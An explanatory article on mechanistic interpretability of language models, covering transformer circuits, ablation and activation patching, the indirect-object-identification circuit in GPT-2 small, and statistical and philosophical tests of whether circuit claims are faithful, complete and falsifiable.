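# Circuits and rival accounts of how a language model computes: what each claims and what would refute it

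## What a circuit in a language model is

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers write the training procedure, but the steps the trained network follows to make a prediction are implicit in millions or billions of learned numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps, and often compare the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Their best-known kind of explanation is the circuit, which attributes one behaviour of the model, such as completing a sentence with the right name, to a small set of its parts connected in a particular way. Researchers disagree about whether language models compute like this, and several rival accounts describe the same computations differently, but all of them start from the same facts about the architecture.

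### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its embedding. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that much circuit research still uses. Each token position has a running vector that starts as the embedding, and every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. The stream itself does no processing, so whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

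Two kinds of parts do the adding. Attention heads are the only ones that move information from one token position to another. For each position, a head assigns weights, summing to one, to that position and the earlier ones; in the jargon, it "attends" to the positions with large weights. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write what one head adds at position *i* as

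$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the residual vector at position *j*, $a_{i,j}$ is the weight on that position, and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that fixes what the head copies. The weights come from a separate calculation, which compares a query vector computed at position *i* with a key vector computed at each position *j*. Where a head attends and what it copies are therefore separate questions, and a circuit explanation has to answer both.

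The other parts are the MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, also called feed-forward blocks), which work on one position at a time. A block multiplies the residual vector by a learned matrix and passes each resulting number through a non-linear function to get its neuron activations. Each neuron then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by one MLP block. Because every part only adds, the final residual vector at the last position is a plain sum:

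$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{l=0}^{11}\sum_{h=0}^{11} \text{head}_{l,h} + \sum_{l=0}^{11} \text{MLP}_{l}$$

That makes one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs, or 157 terms. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Matrix multiplication distributes over sums, so each of the 157 terms makes its own direct contribution to each logit. (A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates this a little. The split is exact only if one treats the scaling factor as a constant.)

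### From a sum to a graph

Later terms depend on earlier ones. A head in layer 9 computes its output from the residual vector at that point, which is the sum of the embedding and everything layers 0 to 8 have added. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for drawing these dependencies. When a part *f* takes the sum *a* + *b* as its input, one arrow runs from *a* to *f* and another from *b* to *f*. Applying the rule to the whole model gives a computational graph, whose nodes are the model's parts and whose edges are the information that passes between them. An arrow can skip many layers, because an early head's output is still in the residual stream when a late head reads it.

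Even a small model's graph has many edges. GPT-2 small has 11,611 if we count one input per head, and 32,491 if we count each head's three inputs separately (for the query, for the keys, and for the content it copies). Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) search the larger graph in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*). This definition leaves the choice of nodes open. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes explicit that what a node stands for depends on the architecture and on how finely the researcher divides it. The 2020 essay that introduced circuits used features as nodes, meaning properties of the input that the model represents internally, and *Mechanistic Interpretability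 for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) does the same. Later work widened the term to allow the transformer's own components as nodes, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes.

According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), most circuits up to early 2025 had attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes. Some newer circuits return to features, which researchers now extract by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses individual neurons as nodes. Researchers can also split a head into a separate node for each token position. The number of parts in a circuit therefore means little unless one knows what counts as a node in its graph.

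### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a part matters by interfering with it and measuring the model's output. Ablation replaces the part's output with one of several uninformative substitutes.

Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero. This is the crudest choice because zero has no special status inside a network. Later parts may rely on the average value of an earlier output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results. Mean ablation substitutes the part's average over a reference set of prompts, which keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes what varies. Resample ablation substitutes the value the part takes on some other real prompt, so later layers at least receive something the model could have produced. Conmy and colleagues prefer it to the other two because more interpretability projects have used it. Resample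 ablation is one form of activation patching, the general technique of copying a part's output from one run of the model into another.

In an invented example, the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Suppose one late head adds 3.0 to Mary's logit and 1.0 to John's, while the rest of the model adds 12.0 and 11.0. Suppose also that no later part of the model responds to a change in that head's output.

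| What stands in for the head's output | Mary's logit | John's logit | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own output (+3.0, +1.0) | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Zero | 12.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| Its mean over prompts with other names (+1.2, +1.2) | 13.2 | 12.2 | 1.0 |
| Its output on a prompt where the answer is John (+1.0, +3.0) | 13.0 | 14.0 | −1.0 |

A logit difference of 3.0 makes Mary about 20 times as probable as John. At −1.0, John is about 2.7 times as probable as Mary. Zeroing and averaging give similar results on this measure, but zeroing also removes the head's general push towards names, which makes other words more probable. The logit difference does not capture that push, which is partly why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than other measures for testing which of two names the model favours.

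A patch can run in either direction. Copying a part's output from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the part was necessary in that run. Copying it from the normal run into the altered one tests whether the part is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can give different results. If a later part needs both parts A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If the later part needs only one of them, corrupting A alone changes nothing, even though A was contributing.

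A patch also reveals only the parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Copying from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" picks out the parts that deal with the landmark, while copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence picks out those that deal with the language.

### The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification

In November 2022, Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a circuit in GPT-2 small for a task they called indirect object identification (IOI). To their knowledge, their work was the largest end-to-end attempt at the time to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model, and it became the field's standard worked example.

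An IOI sentence names two people, repeats one of them, and stops just before the recipient's name, as in the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. The team generated such sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. A short procedure can solve the task by collecting the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

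The team worked backwards from the logits, looking at each step for heads that directly affected the parts already found. They used a refinement called path patching, in which an altered output reaches only chosen parts downstream. This separates a head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. They found 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, and the "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

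| Class | Heads | Active at | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the token just before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and mark where it stands |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "went", using the previous-token record, and give the same signal by another route |
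| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Pick up the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | Take over when the name movers are missing |

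Elhage and colleagues had already found induction heads continuing repeated sequences. If "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier in the text, then at a second "Mr D" such a head makes the next fragment of the surname a more likely prediction. In the IOI circuit, the output of induction heads instead serves as a pointer to the position of the first "John".

The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John" and alter the query vectors of the name movers. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads send two signals, one for which name was repeated and one for where it first appeared. They tested this by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences built to carry the wrong signal. The normal logit difference in this experiment was 3.55. Reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77, and reversing only the position signal lowered it to −0.99. Reversing both lowered it to −3.16,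 so the model preferred John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary. The position of the repeated name therefore matters more than its identity, which one would not guess from the three-step procedure.

The team checked that the name movers copy in general, not only in these sentences. They took the residual vector at a name, passed it through a name mover's copying matrix, and computed the resulting logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

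Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They classified the eight strongest of these that had no other role as backup name movers, though only four closely resemble the originals. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this. The finding complicates the use of ablation, since removing one part can change what the remaining parts do.

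When the team mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference was about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. This comparison measures faithfulness, and the paper also proposed tests of completeness and minimality. The ablation removed only attention heads and left every MLP block in place. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. So the circuit explains how information about names moves between tokens, but it leaves unexplained a good deal of the MLP computation that the task also needs.

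The circuit did yield a prediction. If the model rules out John because that name occurs twice, repeating Mary should cause more errors. An extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

GPT-2 small was already far behind the best models in 2022, and IOI is now used mainly to test methods. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for edges in 2023, and in their main example every head the algorithm kept belonged to the published IOI circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracts circuits for six tasks, including IOI, from Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reuses the 2022 list of heads to study how models compensate for damage.

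In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower question than the original paper. They looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when copied from another prompt, switch the answer more than 90% of the time. That set has three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five other models with the same architecture, all at least 98.9% accurate on the task. At a stricter threshold of 95%, the number is either two or three among models that differ only in their random seed. The 2022 circuit is a finding about one trained network, and its details may not hold even in near copies.

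The usual search procedure takes a set of prompts and returns one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumes a single mechanism performs the task. Chen and colleagues, who defend the dense account, argue instead that many subgraphs with little overlap can each perform IOI, and that none of them is *the* mechanism. Other researchers hold that a model performs a task using a large collection of shallow rules, each of which works for a narrow range of inputs. Geometric accounts describe the computation by the shape of the model's internal states. For example, *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes IOI in six models using small subspaces of their activations. Higher-level accounts describe the computation as an algorithm, or as a workspace that many processes share, regardless of which parts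 of the model implement it.

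## From weak to strong circuit claims

The claim that a model uses a circuit for a task can be very weak or very strong. The weak version is true of every network that can do the task, while the strong version is probably false even of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Someone who attacks the strong version may therefore not disagree with someone who defends the weak one.

### The claims in "Zoom In"

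*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made three general claims about neural networks, based mostly on InceptionV1, a model that classifies photographs. The first is that features are the fundamental units of a network and correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, often with fewer than a dozen features each, and that researchers can rigorously study and understand features and circuits. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks.

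Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative but stated them boldly on purpose, because they think a strong version of a belief is worth stating even at the risk of being wrong. Their precedent was Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two are still part of biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

Their best-developed example is a family of neurons that detect curves. Each neuron responds to curved edges in one orientation and takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights between an early detector and a later one form a five-by-five grid, with the positive weights in the shape of the curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the curve. So the later neuron responds to short pieces of curve with the right tilt all along a longer one. The team then set every weight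 by hand according to this description, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

Olah and colleagues call circuits falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if they edit its weights. If the description of the curve detector is right, for instance, zeroing the positive weights along the curve should make the neuron stop responding to curves. For a small enough circuit, mathematical reasoning can settle such a prediction. But a statement about a few neurons covers very little of what the model does. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could eventually break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits.

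Editing weights tests whether particular connections work as described, but not whether another part of the network does the same job or whether the same weights serve other purposes. The general claims are harder to refute. Weights connect features in any network that has features, so the part of the circuits claim that could be false is that people can understand the circuits, and the essay sets no threshold for that. For universality, the team had only anecdotal evidence, mainly that two kinds of simple feature turn up in several image models. They said a proper test would check whether many models form the same features, not merely correlated ones, with the same weights between them. They also said circuits research could survive if universality turned out to be false.

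### Eight claims of different strength

A bold claim counts as a strong version of an account only if we also state which observations would refute it. It helps to separate eight claims about circuits.

| | Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some subgraph is sufficient: it performs the task on a given dataset with everything outside it ablated | Even the whole network fails the task |
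| 2 | The subgraph is small: it has no more than a stated share of the model's parts | Every subgraph of that size falls below a stated level of faithfulness |
| 3 | It is necessary | The model still performs the task after ablation of the circuit |
| 4 | It is the only one | A subgraph of similar size with largely different parts passes the same tests |
| 5 | It is specific to the task | The task suffers just as much from losing another task's circuit |
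| 6 | Each part has the stated role | A change to a part's output shifts the answer in a way that its role rules out |
| 7 | It holds on new inputs | The model performs the task on a new kind of prompt, but the circuit alone does not |
| 8 | It recurs in other models | Another model performs the task with parts that play different roles |

Sufficiency alone is trivial to achieve, because the whole network is a subgraph of itself and is perfectly faithful, since there is nothing outside it to ablate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar point about explanations. Every network has what they call a straightforward explanation, the full record of its calculation on a given input. That record amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but people learn little from it.

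Requiring a small subgraph rules this out, if researchers fix the size limit and the unit of counting beforehand. The IOI circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but only 1.1% if each head is counted separately at each token position, as Wang and colleagues did. There may also be more than one small, sufficient circuit. The team tried a simpler one with 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and three other heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, whereas the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. But in other tests, where the team removed further heads from both the circuit and the model, the smaller circuit diverged from the model more easily than the larger one did.

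A circuit can be necessary for a task without being the only circuit that can do it. If two circuits can each do the task but share one indispensable head, ablating either circuit removes that head and stops the task, so both are necessary. If the circuits are separate and either can do the task alone, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) separates two ways uniqueness can fail. A behaviour might have several circuits, and a single circuit might have several interpretations. The paper examines both possibilities in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

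A part's apparent role can depend on which inputs the researcher studied. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model and a dataset in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the Spanish article masculine could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and researchers can tell which only by testing inputs that have one property without the other. If it stands for "doctor", the model infers gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias. Lee and colleagues also cite a real case, in which a feature for refusing requests, found with chat-formatted text, did not carry over to web text. They argue that a falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for failure, and that many current interpretations do not meet this standard.

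The eight claims are only roughly in order of strength, and a later one can hold when an earlier one fails. For example, induction heads have a well-supported role in continuing repeated text, but the IOI circuit uses them too, so they are not specific to either task. Evidence for recurrence can also be partial. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at the larger GPT-2 medium and again found that only a few heads directly influence the answer. But not all of those heads attend to the two names, so the name movers may not play quite the same role in that model.

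Researchers sometimes measure one thing and conclude another. *Position* (2026), which audits causal claims in interpretability papers, calls this "validation metric substitution". For example, researchers report a good faithfulness score and treat it as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that the claim needs.

### The Duhem problem

Stating a refuting observation in advance does not guarantee that anyone will accept the refutation. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of science, argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction *O* follows from a hypothesis *H* only together with auxiliary assumptions:

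$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow O$$

If *O* does not occur, we can conclude only that at least one item on the left is false. A researcher who wants to keep *H* can blame an assumption instead.

The knockout of the name movers in the IOI work is a clear example. If these heads copy the answer to the output, and the rest of the model works the same way without them, removing them should make the logit difference collapse. When it hardly fell, Wang and colleagues kept the hypothesis about the name movers and gave up the assumption that the rest of the model works the same way without them.

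*Position* recommends that a paper with a causal claim list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if a key assumption failed. It cites the IOI paper as one that did not state its assumptions. Such a list makes it harder to explain away a bad result by adding a convenient assumption afterward, though it does not remove the Duhem problem.

Blaming an assumption is often right, so one needs a way to tell good rescues from bad ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, borrow a test from the philosopher Samuel Schindler. Suppose someone adds a rescue *R* to an explanation *E* to account for awkward data. The rescue is ad hoc if it makes the data more probable, but neither *E* nor background knowledge *B* supports it. They measure this as

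$$P(R) - P(R \mid E, B)$$

where a higher value is worse. Researchers will rarely have numbers for these probabilities, but they can still ask whether anyone would have had reason to expect the rescue before the awkward result. They can also ask whether it leads to a new prediction that could fail.

### Four common rescues

Backup components do fairly well by this standard. Training with dropout gives some reason to expect redundancy, and Wang and colleagues named particular heads, which allows further predictions. Those heads should take over the copying only when the name movers are missing, and removing both groups should do far more damage than removing the name movers alone. However, the original evidence is weaker than it looks, because the team picked the eight heads for having the largest direct effect after the knockout, so the same knockout cannot count as an independent test. Two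 of the eight also attend equally to both names and copy both, which makes them poor substitutes for a head that picks out the right one. Appealing to backups becomes an evasion if a researcher says only that something must have compensated. Even a specific, testable appeal weakens the original circuit claim, because the name movers are then no longer necessary by themselves.

A researcher can also argue that the experiment used the wrong basis, meaning it divided the network into the wrong parts. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them combines 25 connections that can't be considered separately. A failed intervention on such neurons is therefore weak evidence against circuits made of features. The researcher can test this defense by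 finding better units on one set of data and then using them to predict the effects of interventions on another.

Simply continuing the search until some set of units works is an evasion. Sparse autoencoders make this easy, since one can always enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features per input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see the tendency to do this without clear justification as a sign of ad hoc explanation. They add that some of the features have little effect on the model's output, which makes them in effect free parameters. A successful intervention can also mislead. *Position* cites work on patching a single direction in activation space, where the direction that changes the behaviour may not be the one the behaviour normally depends on.

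When a circuit scores badly, it is reasonable to blame the ablation if the reasons for preferring another do not depend on the score. Wang and colleagues, for example, averaged each head's output over sentences with three unrelated names. IOI sentences all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that the circuit has to detect. The team also averaged only within a template, so that each position kept its grammatical role. These choices are disputable, but the reasons for them would hold even if the circuit had scored badly. Trying several ablations and reporting only the one with the best score is an evasion. Someone who objects to an ablation should be able to predict which results will change under a better one.

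Most circuits leave something unexplained, and their discoverers tend to treat it as minor. The curve detectors have many small weights that Olah and colleagues do not understand, and the IOI circuit falls 13% short of the full model. The handmade curve detectors are one way to test whether the unexplained part is minor, since they show how much of the behaviour the stated algorithm can reproduce.

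The IOI circuit did badly on a similar test. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and looked for sets of heads whose removal affected the two differently. Random sets and whole classes of heads produced only small gaps. A greedy search, which built each set one head at a time to maximize the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The 13-head version did about equally badly, so doubling the number of heads had not solved the problem. These gaps are too large to dismiss what the circuit leaves out as noise.

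Adding more heads is not always an improvement either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer explanations that are hard to vary, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. They define such an explanation as a local maximum of

$$\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the data given the explanation and $k(E)$ is its complexity. At a local maximum, no small edit gains more in accuracy than it costs in complexity. By this measure, a researcher who patches a circuit one head at a time has to show that each head earns its place.

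### Is the IOI circuit a mechanistic explanation?

The eight claims concern what a circuit does and leave open whether a circuit that passes the tests explains anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability by four conditions. It must be model-level, so it concerns the neural network and not the sampling method or tools around it. It must be ontic, referring to real entities inside the model. It must be causal-mechanistic, tracing an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. It must be falsifiable, making testable predictions.

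The IOI circuit is model-level because it explains a difference between logits, which the network computes before a word is sampled. Its nodes are ontic, since attention heads are part of the architecture. The signals said to pass between the heads are less clearly ontic. For a pattern of activations to represent a property, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require that it carry information about the property, that the model use this information, and that an intervention can make the pattern misrepresent the property. The position signal does well on these criteria, since GPT-2 small favoured the wrong name when Wang and colleagues patched in the wrong position.

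Features in general are a harder case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that there may be no clear test of whether a feature is real, but they offer a version of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations respond to interventions as representations should, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation to be badly wrong. The argument is much weaker if several incompatible explanations make the same predictions.

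The IOI circuit has the most trouble meeting the requirement of an unbroken chain. Wang and colleagues do not know what makes the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They did not investigate how the induction heads come to send a position, and for lack of time they skipped some checks on the duplicate-token heads. The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks. On a strict reading, then, it is not a mechanistic explanation, although the field treats it as the standard example of one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more lenient in *Evaluating Explanations*. They rate circuit analysis as a method highly on this condition, and their rubric has a middle grade for explanations that cover part of a network, as the IOI circuit does.

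The circuit account is falsifiable, because its prediction that repeating Mary's name would cause errors could have failed. The prediction held, but in those sentences the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand this mechanism. So there is better evidence that the model behaves as predicted on new inputs than that the circuit works as described on them.

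Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a related distinction between behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate steps to match. The IOI circuit's faithfulness score measures behavioural faithfulness. The three-step procedure for the task also gives the right answers, but it leaves out the position signal, which one could not discover from the outputs alone.

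The four conditions still admit some poor explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the complete record of a network's calculation satisfies all four but lacks simplicity. The conditions also do not guarantee a single answer. Their paper *Evaluating Explanations* describes two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model, although both explanations appeared valid.

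## Testing whether a proposed circuit does the work

Most of the evidence for a circuit comes from ablating parts of the model and measuring how well it still does the task. These tests typically follow three formulas from the IOI work, where $M$ is the set of all the model's parts and $C$ is the circuit. $F(S)$ is the average task score, such as the logit difference, when only the parts in $S$ run normally.

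### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it scores about the same as the full model, so that this gap is small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

A circuit is complete if it also stays close to the model under further damage. For every set $K$ of parts in the circuit, this should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

A circuit is minimal if it has no idle parts. For each part $v$, there must be some set $K$ of the circuit's other parts for which this is large:

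$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

A toy model, adapted from one of theirs, shows why all three are needed. It has five parts. Parts a1 and a2 form one chain, b1 and b2 form another, and d does nothing. The model scores 4 if at least one chain is intact and 0 otherwise.

| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest incompleteness | Minimality score of the weakest part |
|---|---|---|---|
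| a1, a2 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 (remove a1 and a2: the circuit scores 0, the model still 4) | 4 |
| a1, a2, b1, b2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All five parts | 0 | 0 | 0 (for d) |

A single chain is faithful and minimal, but it leaves out half of the mechanism. In the four-part circuit, ablating a1 alone changes nothing, because the other chain still works. Removing a1 matters only when $K$ breaks that other chain. For example, if $K$ is b1 alone, also removing a1 lowers the score from 4 to 0.

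Completeness is a claim about every subset of a circuit, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. A search can therefore refute completeness but can hardly establish it. A search can establish minimality, which requires only one suitable $K$ for each part, but can hardly refute it. Wang and colleagues found a suitable $K$ for every head in the IOI circuit, though some heads needed a carefully chosen one. They set a low bar, since the weakest heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of the full model's.

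### Comparing a circuit with random ones

The formulas don't include a threshold for how small a gap has to be, which leaves that to the researcher's judgement. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such judgements with statistical tests that don't require a search over subsets. They treat a circuit as a set of edges. For each edge outside the circuit, they usually substitute the value from a similar prompt with a key word changed.

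Three of their tests are strict. In each, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so the circuit passes if the test does not reject that hypothesis.

- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. With the tolerance Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit should score higher on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
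- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is knocked out, the model's score on a prompt is statistically independent of the intact model's score. If the two still vary together, some relevant information flows outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** To learn how much a useless edge typically matters, the team added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change in score. They repeated this 10,000 times for the larger circuits and 1,000 times for the others. The null hypothesis for a real edge is that removing it has a bigger effect than removing one of these random edges more than 90% of the time. Rejecting it for even one edge, after a correction for testing many, means that the circuit has unnecessary edges.

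Two looser tests compare the circuit with 100 random circuits. The team built each random circuit by adding random paths between the embeddings and the logits until it reached a chosen size. In both tests, the null hypothesis is unfavourable to the circuit, which passes if the null is rejected. The null for sufficiency is that the circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time. The null for partial necessity is that knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out a random one at most 90% of the time.

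Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two come from tiny transformers that a tool called Tracr compiles from short programs, so the correct circuit is known. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of characters that are x's. Researchers discovered the other four in trained models. Two of these are from toy transformers. The induction circuit continues repeated text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The IOI and greater-than circuits are from GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

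| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The discovered circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the whole model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits outperformed random circuits with 30% of the edges. In all four cases, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out a random set of edges of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit no longer passed this knockout test.

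The equivalence failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem. The test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores by how much, so a circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every prompt would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence for a circuit, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference. The minimality failures are more informative, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness.

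For IOI and greater-than, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone when the substitute values came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that knockout damage is not enough to judge a circuit by.

### Testing what the parts are said to do

All these tests treat a circuit as a list of parts or edges, so a circuit could pass them even if researchers were wrong about what each part computes. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test the whole interpretation. The researcher supplies a simpler graph of human-readable steps and says which part of the model carries out each step. If the interpretation is right, a part's activations should be interchangeable between any two inputs that give its step the same value.

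Suppose a network takes three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and part C is irrelevant. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so swapping A's output between these inputs should not change the network's answer. Replacing C's output with its output on any other input should not change the answer either.

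The algorithm makes all such swaps at once:

1. Pick a random input and start from the model's output.
2. For each part that the hypothesis says matters here, pick another random input that gives the corresponding step the same value.
3. Compute that part's output by applying the same rule to the parts that feed it, and so on back to the input.
4. For parts that the hypothesis says do not matter, use their values on a random input.
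5. Repeat many times and compare the average performance with the original model's.

Redwood Research applied this test to induction heads in a two-layer model with no MLP blocks. The simple account, in which a head finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies what came next, recovered only 35% of the model's performance on text where induction is likely to help. The team then revised the hypothesis so that the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and added some further routes for information. This version recovered 86%. Induction heads are among the best-supported findings in the field, so the low first score suggests that ordinary ablations had failed to reveal much of what the simple account left out.

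A more specific hypothesis makes the algorithm perform more swaps, so it tends to score lower. In a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, a general claim about three heads scored 88% or 84% when combined with one of two sets of details about how some of the heads work. Combined with both sets, it scored 72%. A vague hypothesis can therefore outscore a precise one that is closer to the truth. The method also cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the dataset.

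One author later commented that few people had built on the method, partly because it is awkward to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad. The author thinks the explanations really are unimpressive. The results helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability.

Causal scrubbing judges an interpretation by the model's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also check the states in between. Their interpretation is a program with one step for each stage of the network. A function α translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and a function γ translates them back. The interpretation has to satisfy four axioms, each on all but a fraction ε of inputs:

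| Axiom | What must match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program's state after its first *i* steps, and the network's translated state at the same point |
| Component equivalence | The same two states, but with the program's step *i* starting from the network's own translated state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's final answer before and after the program replaces its first *i* stages |
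| Component replaceability | The network's final answer before and after the program replaces stage *i* alone |

The prefix axioms matter because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, each step is right 95% of the time, but the program may still make an error at some step on every input.

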